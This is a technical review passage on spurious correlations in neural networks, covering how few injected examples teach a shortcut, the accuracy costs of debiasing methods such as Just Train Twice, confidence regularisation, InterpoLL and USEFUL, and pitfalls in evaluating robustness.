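To test how few training examples can teach a model a spurious correlation, researchers added a pattern to a few random training images of one class in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often it raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise covering the whole image, one to three training examples out of 50,000 or more were enough to increase this count significantly. Accuracy on test images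 without the pattern hardly changed. Accuracy on images from other classes with the pattern started to fall further when around 10 to 100 training examples had the pattern.

The effect also occurred with natural photographs. Yang and colleagues removed every image with a particular setting, such as autumn, from the NICO++ training set, then put back a few images of one class in that setting. In five of nine trials, putting back ten images made the network assign significantly more of the other objects in that setting to that class.

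These examples were random, so removing the hardest tenth of a dataset would have left most of them in place. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 result with easy images, since a probability can rise by 0.1 without changing the predicted label. It suggests that removing hard examples can reduce a model's reliance on a feature without eliminating it, especially if the feature is visually prominent.

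A linear model that Yang and colleagues analyse connects the two studies. Let $\gamma$ be the share of one class that has the pattern, $C$ and $S$ the squared sizes of the core and spurious features, $v_c$ and $v_s$ the amounts of noise in them, and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. Solving their equations for small $\gamma$ shows that adding the pattern to an input changes the output by about

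$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{S}{v_s+\lambda}\cdot\frac{v_c+\lambda}{v_c+\lambda+C}$$

Their printed approximation has $S$ instead of $C$ in the last fraction, which does not follow from the equations. The middle fraction is large for a prominent pattern that always looks the same, so even a small $\gamma$ can matter. The last fraction is the part of the label that the core feature leaves unexplained. With $C = 1$ and no weight decay, it rises from 0.09 to 0.5 when the noise in the core feature rises from 0.1 to 1. So the model learns more from the pattern when the core feature is harder to use, which agrees with Mulchandani and Kim's experiments.

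In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, suitable amounts of weight decay or random input noise reduced the effect of the pattern with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but neither removed it completely. The researchers also tried incremental retraining and group influence functions, two ways of removing the influence of chosen examples from a trained network without starting again. Neither method was effective, even though the researchers had added the patterns themselves and knew which examples to delete. Mulchandani and Kim instead removed examples before training the final network, so it never learned from them.

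## What debiasing does to in-distribution accuracy

Most of the methods covered so far raise accuracy on minority examples and lower it on ordinary test data. Arithmetic explains some of that loss. Suppose that 95% of the data are majority examples and two models have the following accuracies.

| | Majority | Minority | In-distribution test (95% majority) | Balanced test (50% majority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
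| Standard model | 99% | 60% | 97.05% | 79.5% |
| Debiased model | 93% | 90% | 92.85% | 91.5% |

The debiased model is 4.2 points worse on one test and 12 points better on the other. If $\alpha$ is the majority share of the test set, the change in average accuracy is

$$\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{majority}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{minority}}$$

At $\alpha = 0.95$, a loss of one point on the majority cancels a gain of 19 points on the minority. The 30-point gain in the table would therefore offset a majority loss of at most 1.6 points. The debiased model would be the more accurate of the two on any test set with a majority share below 83%.

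Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14.1 points, but this added less than 0.2 points to average accuracy because the group makes up 1.2% of the training data. Average accuracy fell by 4.0 points, so the other three groups together must have lost about 4.2.

### The part that no method can avoid

On an in-distribution test, the background helps predict the type of bird. If a bird is pictured on land, its appearance might make "waterbird" four times as likely as "landbird". With equal class sizes, the land background favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. If appearance and background are independent within each class, the combined odds are 19 to 4 for "landbird". "Landbird" is therefore the better guess on this test, but "waterbird" would be better on a balanced test, where the background is unrelated to the type of bird.

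A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Let the bird's appearance give a score with a mean of $+\mu$ for waterbirds and $-\mu$ for landbirds, and a standard deviation of 1. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a classifier that ignores the background has an accuracy of $\Phi(\mu)$ on every group. The classifier with the best in-distribution accuracy shifts its threshold in favour of the label that the background suggests, by

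$$t = \frac{1}{2\mu}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

which gives it an accuracy of $\Phi(\mu+t)$ on the majority and $\Phi(\mu-t)$ on the minority. The table uses $\alpha = 0.95$.

| Accuracy from the bird alone | Best classifier, majority | Best classifier, minority | Best classifier, in-distribution | Cost of ignoring the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 99.3% | 31.8% | 96.0% | 11.8 points |
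| 93.3% | 99.3% | 69.8% | 97.9% | 4.5 points |
| 97.7% | 99.7% | 89.7% | 99.2% | 1.5 points |
| 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

The second row resembles the two invented models above, so a drop of about four points in accuracy does not necessarily mean that the debiasing method wasted anything. The drop almost disappears when the core feature is nearly always clear.

The table also suggests that a method could debias a network with almost no loss of in-distribution accuracy. If training raised the accuracy achieved using only the bird from 93.3% to 97.7%, the network could ignore the background and still come within 0.2 points of the best classifier in the second row. Such improvements are possible because networks often learn the core feature less well than they could under standard training.

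### Avoidable costs and their signs

Debiasing can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the test set. Measuring accuracy separately for each group should help to distinguish the causes.

| Cause | Majority groups | Minority groups | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test rewards the spurious feature | fall | rise | The loss reverses when every group counts equally |
| Fewer training examples | fall | fall, or rise less than expected | A random subset of the same size loses about as much |
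| Overfitting to label errors | fall | hardly rise | Accuracy recovers after retraining without the suspected errors |
| Lost training signal | fall | rise | Accuracy is also low on the majority examples in the training set |
| A shifted threshold | fall for one label, rise for the other | fall for one label, rise for the other | A new threshold restores the old accuracies |

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* reports that training BERT only on the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples lowered its MNLI accuracy by 16.3 points. Training it on a random set of the same size lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, so the smaller dataset explains 4.6 points of the drop and the choice of examples explains the other 11.7.

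Label errors in the test data also lower measured accuracy, because they make correct predictions count as wrong. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues note that QQP's labels are noisy and suggest that this explains part of the 1.9 points BERT lost there after its second fine-tuning, but they did not measure how much. Relabelling a sample of the model's new errors would show how many were due to wrong labels.

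A drop in accuracy caused by lost training signal is hard to distinguish from the unavoidable drop caused by giving up a bias, because in both cases majority accuracy falls and minority accuracy rises. Product of experts, for example, trains the main model mostly on what a biased model gets wrong. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) traces most of this method's drop in MNLI accuracy to the examples that the biased model could solve, from which the main model had received little training. Adding the biased model's predictions back at test time restored the accuracy on MNLI but also brought back the poor performance on HANS, which is consistent with both explanations. Confidence regularisation provides stronger evidence that lost training signal caused the drop, because it reached almost the same HANS accuracy without losing accuracy on MNLI.

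A model can be miscalibrated, meaning that its confidence does not match its accuracy, without becoming less accurate. If it is equally overconfident about every label, the label with the highest probability stays the same. Accuracy falls when the model overestimates the probability of one label in particular, as BERT did with entailment on every HANS pair. A debiasing method can correct this bias or overcorrect it, making that label's probability too low.

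### One result from each type of method

The table gives one MNLI result for each main way of changing or reweighting the data. All of them lowered in-distribution accuracy, but by very different amounts.

| Method | Robustness test | Change in robustness | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a second time on forgettable examples | HANS | +7.6 (62.9 → 70.5) | −1.3 (84.4 → 83.1) |
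| Reweighting with Just Train Twice | worst group, negation | +4.7 (67.9 → 72.6) | −3.8 (82.4 → 78.6) |
| Keeping only the ambiguous third | separate out-of-distribution test | +1.9 (65.0 → 66.9) | −0.1 (90.2 → 90.1) |
| Removing the hardest majority examples, using group labels | worst group, negation | +10.0 (65.9 → 75.9) | −1.7 (82.8 → 81.1) |

The studies used different models and tests, and a ten-point gain in worst-group accuracy is not equivalent to a ten-point gain on HANS, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

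The loss in average accuracy also depends on how researchers choose the settings. Across four datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Liu and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy alone, without limiting the loss in average accuracy. The method becomes standard training when the number of copies $\lambda$ is 1, so a practitioner could try smaller values to reduce that loss, accepting a smaller gain in worst-group accuracy.

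Le Bras and colleagues report a drop of nearly 21 points for ImageNet, but they measured it on a filtered test set, as they did with SNLI, so it is not a loss of in-distribution accuracy.

### Confidence regularisation

Reweighting and product of experts reduce how much a model learns from majority examples. Confidence regularisation instead keeps every example in training and softens the teacher's probabilities that the main model learns to match. In *Mind the Trade-off*, the biased model that controls the softening uses only the spurious feature. If $\beta_i$ is its probability for the correct label of example $i$, and $\hat p_{i,j}$ is the teacher's probability for label $j$, the new target for label $j$ is

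$$S_{i,j} = \frac{\hat p_{i,j}^{\,1-\beta_i}}{\sum_k \hat p_{i,k}^{\,1-\beta_i}},$$

and the main model, with probabilities $p_{i,j}$, minimises

$$-\sum_j S_{i,j}\log p_{i,j}$$

Suppose the teacher gives the three MNLI labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If $\beta_i = 0.1$, the targets are about 0.87, 0.06 and 0.06, close to the original probabilities. If $\beta_i = 0.9$, they are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The correct label still has the highest target, so the model can learn the right answer, but predicting it with probability 0.90 now increases the loss. At $\beta_i = 1$, all three targets are one third, and the example provides no information about the label. The true label affects the targets only through $\beta_i$ and the teacher, so the main model can also learn the teacher's mistakes.

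Accuracy on MNLI was 84.3% with and without the method, while accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1% over five runs. Product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS, but its accuracy on the MNLI test set was 1.6 points lower than that of standard training. This suggests that much of its loss in MNLI accuracy was avoidable.

Accuracy on HANS rose by 13.8 points where the second sentence is an unbroken string of words from the first, and by 9.3 points where it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. Accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, from 72.4% to 73.3%, where the second sentence uses words from the first in any order.

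Two simpler versions produce part of the improvement. BERT scored 64.4% on HANS when trained on the teacher's unmodified probabilities, and 65.3% when examples were reweighted by the modified probability of the correct label. Both versions slightly improved accuracy on MNLI, so training on softer targets helps even when it is not aimed at the spurious feature.

Confidence regularisation also improved calibration. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured over predictions grouped by confidence. On MNLI it fell from 9.0 to 5.4, compared with 7.7 for product of experts.

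Confidence regularisation did lower in-distribution accuracy on QQP, from 88.4% to 85.0% on paraphrases and from 92.5% to 91.5% on other pairs. On PAWS, accuracy on pairs that are not paraphrases rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%. The biased model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of the QQP training examples, compared with 12% for MNLI. More than half of the QQP targets were therefore close to uniform and gave the main model little to learn from. With 2,500 PAWS pairs available for training, the method reached 77.1% accuracy on other PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for standard training on the same data. The method thus seems to need enough training examples that a model cannot classify correctly from the spurious feature alone.

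The original version also requires a biased model designed around a known spurious feature, a requirement that Utama and colleagues' later general-purpose model removes.

### InterpoLated Learning

A more recent method leaves the labels and their weights unchanged and alters the network's internal representations instead. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, call it InterpoLL. They train a weak model, TinyBERT, and treat the examples it gets wrong as minority examples. Whenever a majority example $x_i$ comes up in training, they draw a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label and mix the two representations:

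$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_i) + \lambda\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_j)$$

Here $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the part of the network before the final classifier, and $\lambda$ is drawn at random between 0 and 0.5 each time. The network then predicts the label from $z_i$. Minority examples keep their own representations.

The range of $\lambda$ makes sense if we treat a representation as the sum of a core part and a spurious part. Two examples with the same label have similar core parts, so mixing preserves them. If their spurious parts are $+s$ and $-s$, the mixture contains $(1-2\lambda)s$. Half of the spurious signal remains at the average $\lambda$ of 0.25, none remains at 0.5, and its sign reverses above 0.5. Real representations don't separate this neatly, but Korakakis and colleagues found that a range from 0 to 1 gave much worse results.

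They also compared several debiasing methods in the same setting, which is more informative than comparing results across studies. FDCL18 is a dataset of tweets labelled for abusive language.

| | MNLI | HANS | FDCL18, average | FDCL18, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.9% | 62.4% | 81.3% | 35.6% |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 53.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1% | 71.8% | 76.1% | 55.6% |
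| Confidence regularisation | 84.7% | 71.9% | 76.3% | 55.9% |
| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 57.3% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 78.8% | 61.2% |

InterpoLL had the largest gains in robustness, and its loss on MNLI was within the variation between runs. On FDCL18 it lost 2.5 points, less than the other debiasing methods but too much to support the claim that majority accuracy does not suffer. Korakakis and colleagues acknowledge that InterpoLL can reduce in-distribution accuracy. Confidence regularisation lost 5 points on FDCL18, so its result on MNLI doesn't generalise to every task either.

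Training with InterpoLL takes about 5 hours on MNLI, compared with 4 for standard training and 8 for Just Train Twice. The method does not depend heavily on the weak model. When the minority examples were those that BERT itself got wrong after two epochs, accuracy was 84.5% on MNLI and 75.3% on HANS. InterpoLL also improved the HANS accuracy of T5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, from 78.9% to 84.5%.

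Korakakis and colleagues also tested training data with 5% wrong labels, reporting an MNLI accuracy of 41.8% for standard training and 64.8% for InterpoLL. This is weak evidence that InterpoLL resists label errors, because it is implausible that so few would halve BERT's accuracy.

### Improving in-distribution accuracy with USEFUL

Training dynamics can also improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, developed a method called USEFUL for datasets without a dominant spurious feature:

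1. Train a network for the first 5% to 10% of the usual number of epochs.
2. Within each class, divide the examples into two clusters by the network's outputs.
3. Add one extra copy of every example in the cluster with the higher average loss.
4. Train a new network from the beginning on the enlarged dataset.

On CIFAR-10, the network forgot examples in the high-loss cluster 14.7 times on average and those in the other cluster 3.8 times. The high-loss images often show a small or partly hidden object, while the others show the whole object clearly. About 30% of CIFAR-10 examples received an extra copy, as did between 45% and 60% of the examples in four other image datasets.

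The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights where small changes hardly increase the loss. If $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, SAM updates the weights $W$ by

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(W_t + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(W_t)}{\lVert \nabla L(W_t)\rVert}\right)$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first takes a step of length $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights. Each update requires two gradient computations, so training takes twice as long.

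Nguyen and colleagues prove that SAM learns features at more even speeds than gradient descent early in training. They use the same kind of two-layer network as Deng and colleagues, where a filter's match $x$ with a feature grows in proportion to $A x^2$. The constant $A$ depends on the feature's strength and frequency. Leaving out constants, the uphill step reduces the match to $x - \rho A x^2$, so growth under SAM is proportional to

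$$A x^2 (1 - \rho A x)^2$$

The last factor is smaller for features with a large $A$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $x = 0.5$, the factor is 0.60 for a feature with $A = 0.9$ and 0.95 for one with $A = 0.1$. SAM therefore slows the fast feature by 40% and the slow one by only 5%, but it still learns the fast feature first.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for a single early update, ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the same direction as SAM if the slow feature in the data is suitably strengthened. USEFUL approximates this strengthening by repeating examples that lack the fast feature. If 70% of the examples have the fast feature, adding one copy of each of the others raises the relative pull of the slow feature by a factor of 1.3. The ideal strength changes with the weights, so the theorem does not imply that one extra copy is the right number, but in practice one worked better than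 two, three or four.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, USEFUL reduced test error from 5.07% to 4.79% with ordinary training and from 4.23% to 4.04% with SAM. With both SAM and strong data augmentation, it reduced the error from 4.06% to 3.49%. The table compares USEFUL with other ways of emphasising difficult examples.

| Change to ordinary training | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.07% (± 0.04) |
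| USEFUL | 4.79% (± 0.05) |
| Just Train Twice | 4.89% (± 0.03) |
| Repeat misclassified examples | 4.98% (± 0.17) |
| Repeat the half with the highest loss | 5.27% (± 0.10) |
| Double the loss of the examples that USEFUL repeats | 5.33% (± 0.09) |

Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy on all four of Liu and colleagues' datasets but raised it here, so the effect of emphasising difficult examples varies. The last row is surprising because doubling an example's loss gives it the same total weight as repeating it. Repeating examples also increases the number of parameter updates by about 30%, but random repetition worked less well than USEFUL, so longer training is not the whole explanation. Separate copies also appear in different mini-batches and with different random crops, which may help.

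The improvement from 5.07% to 4.79% amounts to 28 of the 10,000 test images. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of six candidate clustering epochs. If they compared the candidates on the test set, some of the gain could come from that choice. USEFUL also helped on other datasets and architectures, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Repeating difficult examples could also repeat mislabelled ones. When Nguyen and colleagues gave 10% of CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, USEFUL still reduced classification error from 7.20% to 6.64%. With 20% wrong labels, the reduction was smaller, from 9.26% to 8.88%. Both experiments used MixUp, which trains on mixtures of images and their labels and limits the damage from wrong labels, so they do not show that USEFUL is safe to use on mislabelled data without MixUp.

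These results differ from the debiasing results because the fast feature in Nguyen and colleagues' theory is sometimes absent but never misleading. Gradient descent learns it first if $\alpha\beta_e^3 > \beta_d^3$, where $\alpha$ is the share of examples that have it, and $\beta_e$ and $\beta_d$ are the strengths of the fast and slow features. The condition for a spurious feature in Deng and colleagues' network has $2\alpha-1$ in place of $\alpha$, because minority examples slow the learning of that feature. In Nguyen and colleagues' setting, a network can learn the slow feature better without losing the fast one, and both help on the test set.

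The background in Waterbirds is misleading. USEFUL raised accuracy on Waterbirds by 5.8 points, but the test set was balanced, and accuracy on a balanced set can rise while in-distribution accuracy falls. Adding one extra copy of each example in the high-loss clusters is also a mild correction for such a strong correlation. Even if those clusters contained exactly the minority examples, the minority share of the training data would rise only from 5% to 9.5%.

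## Checking that the model has become more robust

Worst-group accuracy can rise because someone used group labels to choose the settings, because the classes are better balanced, or because of a lucky random seed, so a higher score does not by itself show that a debiasing method works.

### How group labels enter through the validation set

A method that trains without group labels can still depend on them, because somebody has to choose its settings. In most published comparisons, researchers do this as follows:

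1. Train the model with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and weight decay.
2. Measure worst-group accuracy after every epoch on validation examples that have group labels.
3. Keep the combination and the epoch with the highest value, and report that model's test accuracy.

For each method, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and trained for 360 epochs on Waterbirds, so they used group labels to choose among up to 18,000 candidate models. For Just Train Twice, the settings include how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it gets wrong, so the group labels influence which examples the method emphasises and by how much.

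To measure this dependence, they also chose the settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows worst-group test accuracy averaged over CelebA, Waterbirds, MNLI and CivilComments. The last column is the first column minus the losses they report.

| | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **No group labels in training** | | |
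| Standard training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Sampling classes equally | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Cutting classes to equal size | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| **Group labels in training** | | |
| Sampling groups equally | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Cutting groups to equal size | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Using group labels to choose the settings improved standard training by 15.6 points. Replacing standard training with Just Train Twice added only 0.6 points when both had settings chosen this way. Without group labels to choose the settings, Just Train Twice did worse than standard training.

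Selecting models by worst-group accuracy is still common, even for methods that train without group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final checkpoint of every method it compares this way. This makes the comparison fair, but does not show how any of the methods would perform for someone without group labels. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) gives further evidence that the validation labels matter most. Its method guesses the groups of the training examples, and quite inaccurate guesses did relatively little harm as long as the method tuned itself to lower the worst-group loss on validation data.

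Having a few group labels does not fully solve the problem. If the worst group has 100 validation examples and a model's true accuracy on it is 80%, the standard error is 4 points. Among 50 equally good models with independent errors, the best would appear to reach about 89%, but the choice would be random. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies learning algorithms for many groups, found that with little validation data, tuning by overall loss was often more reliable than tuning by worst-group loss. When there are many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends choosing settings by the average accuracy of the few worst groups. Using the three worst groups led to higher worst-group test accuracy than using only the single worst.

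Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) note in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that researchers have proposed only a few methods that require no group labels for training or validation. They cite Bayat and colleagues' memorisation-aware training as one example.

### Balancing classes and groups

Every classification dataset has class labels, so anyone can balance the classes. In the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, sampling the classes equally did about as well as Just Train Twice, or better, on every dataset, and an epoch took about half as long. On CelebA, equal sampling reached 82.9% (± 2.2), compared with 75.6% (± 7.7) for Just Train Twice. On CivilComments, the two methods were almost equal, at 67.5% and 67.8%.

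The method of balancing classes matters. Discarding examples until the classes were the same size gave only 51.2% on CivilComments, ten points below standard training. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding examples can accidentally remove most of a rare group.

With group labels, discarding examples works much better. Balancing the groups this way on Waterbirds leaves only 224 training images (4 × 56), less than 5% of the data, yet it beat Just Train Twice by 3.5 points. This control also depends less on tuning than the others. With only weak weight decay and no early stopping, its average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points, compared with 9.9 for Just Train Twice.

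MNLI is an exception, since group DRO reached 78.0% there and no other method passed 70%. Only about 7% of the MNLI training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the model must learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that strict balancing discards too much data, given how mild this correlation is. Balancing may therefore not be the best control on every dataset.

### Why retraining the last layer works

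Retraining only the last layer, as in deep feature reweighting, is another control that takes little compute. LaBonte and colleagues found that it also helped when the held-out data were no better balanced than the training data, but they could not explain why. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested two explanations in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

They first hypothesised that neural collapse was involved. In neural collapse, a network's internal representations of the training examples in each class shrink towards a single point, and majority examples would determine where that point lies. The representations of held-out examples do not collapse, so refitting the layer on them might produce a less biased classifier. But they found no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training.

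They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they also included the held-out examples in standard training. Refitting the last layer helped significantly only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was worse balanced. The results were close to those of standard training on data with the same ratio as the held-out set. The correlation between the two sets of results averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments but was weaker on CelebA and MNLI.

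The earlier gains on CelebA and CivilComments largely reflect a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by sampling some examples more often, which can make standard training much less robust on these datasets, so refitting had more room to improve the results. On Waterbirds, the held-out set in their main experiments had better-balanced groups than the training set, but this does not explain the gain when the held-out images came from the training set.

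Some methods improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, a method from 2023, refits the last layer with a weight on each held-out example proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the original network's probability for the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ balances the classes, and $\gamma$ is a setting. If $\gamma = 4$, an example with a probability of 0.05 has about 37 times the weight of one in the same class with a probability of 0.95. If $\gamma = 0$, only the class balancing remains. Hill and colleagues conclude that this method succeeds because high-loss examples are more often minority examples. The same reasoning suggests a useful test of any difficulty score: use it to weight a few held-out examples, refit the last layer, and see whether that does as well as retraining the whole network.

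Worst-group accuracy also depends on where the balanced examples come from. *ProME* (2026) keeps a network's representations fixed and refits the last layer with group-balanced examples from either the training set or the validation set. Validation examples gave a worst-group accuracy 18.68 points higher than training examples on Waterbirds, where the smallest training group has 56 images, but only 1.83 points higher on CelebA, where it has 1,387. It is therefore unfair to compare a method that refits on labelled validation data with one that uses such data only to choose settings, especially when the smallest group is tiny.

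Holstege and colleagues propose a change to the last layer that needs no group labels. Weight decay normally penalises the squared size of the layer's weights. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the representations along direction $k$, and $v_k$ how much the classifier uses that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. The penalty is then proportional to

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

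If the background has a variance of 25 and the bird a variance of 1, the penalty for using the background is only 1/25 of the penalty for using the bird. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling and decorrelating the representations so that every direction has a variance of 1.

Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy on simulated data when there were fewer noise features than examples. In these data, 90% of examples belonged to the majority, and the spurious feature had five times the scale of the core feature. Standard training did much worse as the number of noise features grew, because the model used them to memorise the minority examples. Holstege and colleagues also report improvements on standard benchmarks. But whitening would amplify a small-scale spurious feature, so it is safest when the spurious feature is dominant.

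### Whether debiasing teaches new features

Izmailov and colleagues tested the assumption behind last-layer retraining, that standard training already teaches a network the core feature. They took networks trained in different ways and refitted the last layer of each on held-out data with balanced groups. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a network with standard training from 68.8% to 91.1%. The accuracy of a network trained with group DRO fell slightly, from 90.6% to 90.0%.

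If $A$ is the worst-group accuracy of a trained network and $R$ is its worst-group accuracy after refitting, the gain from debiasing splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{debiased}} - A_{\text{standard}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{debiased}} - R_{\text{standard}})}_{\text{better features}} + \underbrace{\big[(R_{\text{standard}} - A_{\text{standard}}) - (R_{\text{debiased}} - A_{\text{debiased}})\big]}_{\text{better use of features}}$$

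Group DRO's total gain on Waterbirds is 21.8 points. Changes in the features contribute −1.1 points, and better use of the features contributes 22.9. After refitting, no robust training method that Izmailov and colleagues tried across six image and text datasets beat standard training by more than one or two points.

The benchmark explains some of this. A ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% on Waterbirds after the researchers fitted just its last layer. A larger network, ConvNeXt, reached 94.0% in the same way, and training it fully on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. Without pretraining, a ResNet-50 did poorly even with its last layer refitted. Pretraining on ImageNet already teaches a network much about recognising birds, so Waterbirds is a poor test of whether a debiasing method does so. On the other datasets, training on the target data did improve the features.

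Izmailov and colleagues tested group DRO and reweighting by class or group, not methods based on training dynamics, so fine-tuning on forgettable examples or repeating misclassified ones may still improve a network's features. But their result means that higher worst-group accuracy is not enough evidence of such an improvement. Researchers would also have to show that the debiased network still outperforms the baseline after the last layer of both is refitted on the same balanced data. This test is especially relevant to networks trained from scratch, which cannot have learned the core feature in pretraining.

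### Variation between runs

Two networks with the same data and settings can rely on a spurious feature to very different degrees. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the classifier on top and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run. The table shows how much accuracy varied on HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

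| How the second sentence reuses the first | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, not as one unbroken string | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| – of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Unbroken string of words | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Complete grammatical unit | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

The overall HANS score hides most of this variation. It averages six equally large categories, so a 12-point change in one of them moves the average by only two points. A method can therefore have a stable overall score while its effect on a particular kind of sentence is mostly chance.

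The number of runs needed depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two methods, each averaged over $n$ runs, is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of $\sigma = 12$ points between runs, the standard error of the difference between two methods' mean scores is 9.8 points for three runs of each method and 7.6 for five. For a gain of 10 points to equal two standard errors, researchers would need 12 runs of each method, and for a gain of 5 points they would need 47. Methods that continue training an existing model allow a more precise comparison, because researchers can measure the change within each run.

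Reporting only the mean can also mislead. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of these 100 models, which found that models using sentence structure and models relying on word overlap lay in separate low-loss regions. A debiasing method might raise the mean by moving a few more runs into the sentence-structure region while leaving the others unchanged, so individual scores are worth reporting too.

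Repeating only the fine-tuning still underestimates how much results vary. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared BERT models whose pretraining had also started from different seeds. Pairs of models from the same pretraining run agreed on 88.3% of the HANS examples that contradict the overlap rule, compared with 81.9% for pairs from different runs. A method tested on a single pretrained model may therefore work less well on another, even one with the same architecture.

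### More than one spurious feature

Li and colleagues showed with UrbanCars that a model can become more robust to one spurious feature by relying more on another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, lists how shortcuts interact as an open problem.

Suppose a background and a nearby object each match the label in 95% of training images, independently of each other. A method finds the images with a misleading background and repeats them until they make up half of the data. The background then no longer predicts the label, but the object still matches the label in 95% of images, including among the repeated ones. A network that relied on the background is now more likely to learn the object.

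A researcher who tests for only one shortcut can miss that the model has come to rely more on another. When Just Train Twice's first model was trained for longer on UrbanCars, the final model relied less on the co-occurring object but more on the background, so a researcher who tested only the object would have reported an improvement.

The same problem affects language models. HANS cannot show, for example, whether a model has started to rely more on negation words or on the second sentence alone. A second test should therefore check for reliance on a feature that the method did not target, since another set of sentences with high word overlap would mostly repeat the first test.

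### Tests on large language models

Direct evidence on large language models is limited, and the clearest test found no benefit. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 pairs from SNLI. They then ran the model on another 10,000 pairs and replaced randomly chosen training pairs with pairs it had misclassified, up to 500 per label. As a control, they swapped in random pairs instead. They based the method on Just Train Twice and the work of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues. The fine-tuning results in the table are averages over five runs.

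| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI | Six challenging datasets | Five easier datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 pairs | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| With random pairs swapped in | 92.6% | 59.5% | 79.2% |
| With misclassified pairs swapped in | 92.3% | 59.4% | 78.6% |

On average, swapping in the misclassified pairs did no better than swapping in random ones, but accuracy changed more on individual tests. It rose from 56.2% to 62.9% on a test of cause and effect and fell from 61.4% to 56.9% on a test of implied meaning.

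The experiment differs from the original methods in ways that may matter. A model that is right on 92.5% of SNLI would misclassify only about 750 of the 10,000 candidates, so the change to the training data was small. GPT-4o-mini is also a strong scoring model, and its errors may be mostly mislabelled or ambiguous pairs. Swayamdipta and colleagues found many such pairs among low-confidence SNLI examples. The provider's fine-tuning service did not show how predictions changed during training, so Stacey and colleagues could not count forgetting events. None of the 11 test sets isolates a known spurious feature.

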